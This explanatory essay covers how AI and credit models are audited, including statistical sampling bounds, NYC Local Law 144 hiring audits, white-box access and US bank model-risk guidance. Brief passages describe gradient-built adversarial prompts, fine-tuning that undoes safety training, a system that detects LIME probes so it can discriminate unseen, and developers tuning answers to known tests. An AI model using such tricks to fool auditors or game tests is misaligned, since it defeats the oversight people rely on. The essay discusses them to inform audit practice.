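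An auditor who has only documents can check them against one another. A validation report dated a week after launch would disprove a claim that the lender validated the model before launch, and a report on version 3 wouldn't support a claim about version 5. Even if the documents are consistent, the auditor must still rely on the lender's account of how the model behaves.

Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 belong mostly at this level. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published this standard in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. For example, the organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. Separate certification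 bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. They review documents, interview staff and sample records, and normally return each year during the certificate's three-year term.

The certificate means that the management system met the standard within a stated scope, not that any particular model is accurate, fair or explainable. A certified vendor could still sell a biased credit model if its procedures had failed to detect the bias. But the certificate is some evidence that the vendor has people whose job is to look for faults. A buyer should check that the scope includes the product, since a certificate for one division may not cover another. The buyer can also ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the vendor lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving others out.

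### Testing by query

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system. The same approach works on a scorecard and on a language model, and it is easy to repeat. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the auditor queries the version that customers use, with the same instructions and filters.

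An auditor can confirm that a fault exists by producing an example of it. Absence is harder to establish, but a random sample can at least limit how common a fault is likely to be. Suppose an auditor picks 300 customer questions at random and a shop's chatbot answers all of them correctly. If the chatbot's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

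p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If a chatbot answers 300 test questions without a failure, the auditor can be reasonably confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of questions. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions tested, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 questions without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Even with no failures in the test, a chatbot that handles a million questions a year could give about 10,000 wrong answers.

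The calculation is valid only if the sample represents the questions customers ask. Suppose 10% of customers write in Polish and the chatbot gets a fifth of their questions wrong, but all 300 test questions are in English. The overall failure rate is then at least 2%, twice the supposed upper bound, and testing thousands more English questions wouldn't reveal the problem. A representative sample would contain about 30 questions in Polish. If the chatbot answered all 30 correctly, its failure rate for Polish speakers could still be as high as 9.5%.

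Rewording each of 30 questions ten ways doesn't produce 300 independent cases, because the chatbot will tend to get all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong. The bound also doesn't apply when people are trying to make the system fail, because they don't send typical questions.

The result also applies only to the version the auditor tested, so the shop needs a new sample whenever the provider updates the model. That sample should contain new questions, because Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

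### Decisions and their outcomes

An auditor can query a model to see what it predicts, but needs records to find out whether the predictions came true. Suppose the lender's model gave 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default each, and 90 of them defaulted instead of the expected 50. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference, although a recession that hit all the borrowers at once might. The auditor can therefore refute the claim that the estimates were accurate for these borrowers. If 50 had defaulted, the estimates would have been right on average, but they could still have been too high for some groups and too low for others.

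The main gap in such records is whether refused applicants would have repaid, which nobody knows. Hiring records have the same gap, since an employer can't observe how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

Records can also show how often different groups succeed. A common measure in hiring is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the impact ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this disparity is worth investigating.

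It doesn't show what caused the disparity. The selection tool might penalise career breaks, which are more common among women. But the same figures can also arise when the tool selects men and women at identical rates for every job:

| | Men who applied | Men selected | Women who applied | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 200 | 80 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Office job | 100 | 10 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
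| Both jobs | 300 | 90 (30%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |

Here the disparity arises because more women applied for the job that was harder to get. An auditor would need the figures for each job, not only the bottom row, to distinguish this from discrimination. The auditor could then use paired applications to test whether the tool responds to an applicant's sex. A ratio of 1 wouldn't rule out discrimination, because the tool could select equal shares of men and women while rejecting better-qualified women.

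### New York City's hiring audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) made impact ratios compulsory for some employers from July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement.

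Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that definition. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, since the employer may have concluded that the law didn't apply. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this situation. It also objects to the law's term "bias audit", because the audits measure only differences in selection rates, and only by race and gender.

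For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing every audit they could. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that over 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

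The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish one below 0.8 and still comply. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. High ratios weren't necessarily reassuring, because of the data used to calculate them.

Auditors could pool records from several employers that used the same tool, so an employer could rely on an audit that included few or none of its own decisions. Readers often had no way to tell. When there weren't enough real records, auditors could use "test data", and they did so in 16% of the reports. One auditor generated candidates' scores with a random number function, so the resulting ratios didn't measure how the tool scored real people.

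Missing information about applicants was the most widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has A known applicants, S of whom the tool selected, and x applicants are unknown, then

S / (A + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (S + x) / (A + x)

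The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit applies if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. The true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, which gives a ratio from 0.6 to about 1.27.

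With these assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The missing data therefore makes the published ratios uncertain, but it doesn't show that most of the true ratios are below 0.8.

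The law has another weakness when tools score candidates. Auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for the audit company Holistic AI, argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them, no woman gets an interview.

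Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's system "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The agency hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

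The Comptroller's findings concern compliance with the law, so they don't show that 17 employers used biased tools. They do show how much a document check depends on the reviewer's care. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, these include interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, so the agency would check more than documents. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a larger budget and a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day.

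### Looking inside the model

Casper and colleagues consider querying a system insufficient for an audit because it has too many possible inputs to test them all. An auditor has to guess which inputs might cause trouble and can easily miss rare failures.

An auditor with white-box access can use software to calculate which small changes to an input would bring the model closer to a particular failure, make those changes, and repeat until the model fails. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them. The auditor can also train the model on a few new examples to see whether harmful abilities return. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a few examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

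Access to internals also lets an auditor study the parts of a system separately. Suppose a bank's chatbot refuses to give illegal advice. The model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may be blocking its answers. An auditor who sees only the chatbot's replies can't easily tell which, but the difference matters if the bank plans to use the same model without the filter.

Black-box audits that rely on post-hoc explanations can also be fooled. LIME, for example, explains a decision by testing the model on altered copies of a real applicant, many of them unrealistic. A dishonest owner could build a system that recognises these copies and treats them fairly while discriminating against real people, so the explanation would look harmless. Access to the code would make this trick much easier to find.

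Casper and colleagues are too optimistic about ruling faults out. In their example, an auditor worries that a language model adapts its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against the problem than reassuring answers. In practice, an auditor can only show that the classifiers they tried failed, and another might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis of large models remains an open challenge. Anthropic's researchers were similarly cautious after tracing the hidden goal they had trained into a version of Claude, because they expected the method to miss important problems.

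If a model is small and readable, however, such as a scorecard, an auditor who has all its rules can confirm that religion isn't an input, or that more debt never improves the score, without testing any applicants. White-box access therefore gives the firmest guarantees for the models that are easiest to understand. The auditor would still have to check that the lender uses that scorecard and that no other input stands in for religion.

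### The case against deeper access

Checks that require deeper access to a model take more skill and time. Anyone with a list of cases can query a chatbot, but examining activations takes specialists, and circuit tracing takes them hours for a single short prompt.

Developers also worry that an audit could leak their secrets. A competitor that obtained a model's parameters could copy years of work, and a criminal could remove the model's safeguards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists the lower risk of leaks as an advantage of black-box audits. Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also have less respectable reasons for resisting a thorough audit, which could expose poor performance or careless management and lead to lawsuits.

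When Google lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google has a point about performance, because nobody can read a model's accuracy from its code, but an auditor may need to check more than accuracy.

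Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. The developer could keep the model on its own servers and run the auditor's tests there, so the auditor never holds a copy. The auditor could develop those tests on a mock version first. Where this is too restrictive, the auditor could work at the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements already bind financial auditors, who routinely see sensitive information. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

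These proposals answer the objection about secrecy better than the one about security. Casper and colleagues admit that some combinations of internal data might let an auditor reconstruct the parameters, and that designing a service that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem. The proposals also do little about cost.

The level of access an auditor needs therefore depends on the claim being checked. Paired applications are still the cheaper way to test, for example, whether religion changes a lender's decisions. White-box access is worth the expense when a failure would be rare but very serious, or when someone may be hiding it. A deployer that rents a closed model can grant this access only if its contract with the provider allows it.

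### US guidance for banks

Banks have more experience checking models than most businesses. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced model risk guidance dating from 2011. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, divides validation into three parts.

- **Conceptual soundness.** The validator assesses the model's design, assumptions and data, and the developer's tests. Where examining the theory isn't practical, the regulators suggest alternatives such as interpretability measures or a comparison with other models.
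- **Outcomes analysis.** The validator compares the model's predictions with what happened, such as estimated and actual defaults.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank keeps checking after launch, because its products, its customers and the economy may change.

Interpretability is therefore one way to do one part of validation. A validator could examine a gradient boosting model with SHAP, or fit an additive model to the same loans and investigate the applicants for whom the two models' predictions differ. The second approach doesn't require explaining the gradient boosting model, but it won't reveal a fault that both models share.

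The same principles apply to models from vendors. A bank may not receive the code, data or methodology, but it should still try to understand the model's design and the data used to develop it, and should monitor the results itself. Regulators elsewhere differ on what to do when a bank can't do this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best available information, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a vendor's model unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it.

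SR 26-2 isn't enforceable. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that scores applicants with gradient boosting can follow SR 26-2, but if it uses a language model for the same decision, it has to work out its own controls. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework was a poor fit for language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test their agents.

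The change also removed earlier guidance on explainability. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the model risk booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the booklet's 2021 edition for the principle that, when a model's soundness is hard to evaluate, someone should determine whether the model is explainable enough for its use. The bulletin also announced that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

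### Accepting a model that nobody can fully explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider what a bank should do when its best model isn't explainable enough, which SR 26-2 leaves each bank to decide. Supervisors usually demand the most scrutiny for the riskiest models, and a lack of explainability makes a model riskier. The models that are hardest to explain therefore face the strictest demands for explanation, and a bank may have to abandon the model that best predicts defaults.

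A Financial Stability Institute paper proposes that regulators set a standard of explainability for each kind of use and allow limited exceptions. A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in various scenarios. It could use a model that fell somewhat short of the standard only if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better", and regulators would consider how much harm the model's errors could do.

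The bank would also need safeguards, which could include frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent results under varying conditions. People would oversee its decisions, and automatic "circuit breakers" would stop it in extreme situations. For example, a lender might suspend automatic approvals if the approval rate suddenly doubled. If a use could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as a relevant fault appeared.

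Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, because an error could leave the bank unable to absorb those losses. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain types of risk, or setting a stricter limit on how far the models can lower a bank's capital requirement.

The proposal is sensible for performance, since a bank can measure whether one model predicts defaults better than another. Its safeguards are weaker against discrimination. A model may treat a religious minority unfairly but consistently, in which case it would pass a stability test and never trigger a circuit breaker. Regulators that grant an exception should therefore also require tests for discrimination, which a bank can run without being able to explain the model.

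### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to avoid reporting bad results. New York City's rules define a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), but the employer hires the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have favoured its clients, or employers might have stopped using tools that failed.

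Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing as a model. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act contains rules on auditors' independence, and a public board sets standards that registered auditors must follow. AI auditing had no widely adopted norms when they wrote in January 2024. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. It doesn't require an independent audit, and it doesn't cover ordinary hiring or credit models.

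Bank validators often work for the bank whose models they check. SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", meaning validators need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. An outsider may be more independent but know less about the business and have no power to make anyone act on the findings.

Casper and colleagues recommend that every audit disclose the auditor's access and methods. A business that commissions an audit can put this requirement in the contract, along with the exact model version, the source of the test cases and the auditor's right to publish an unfavourable result.
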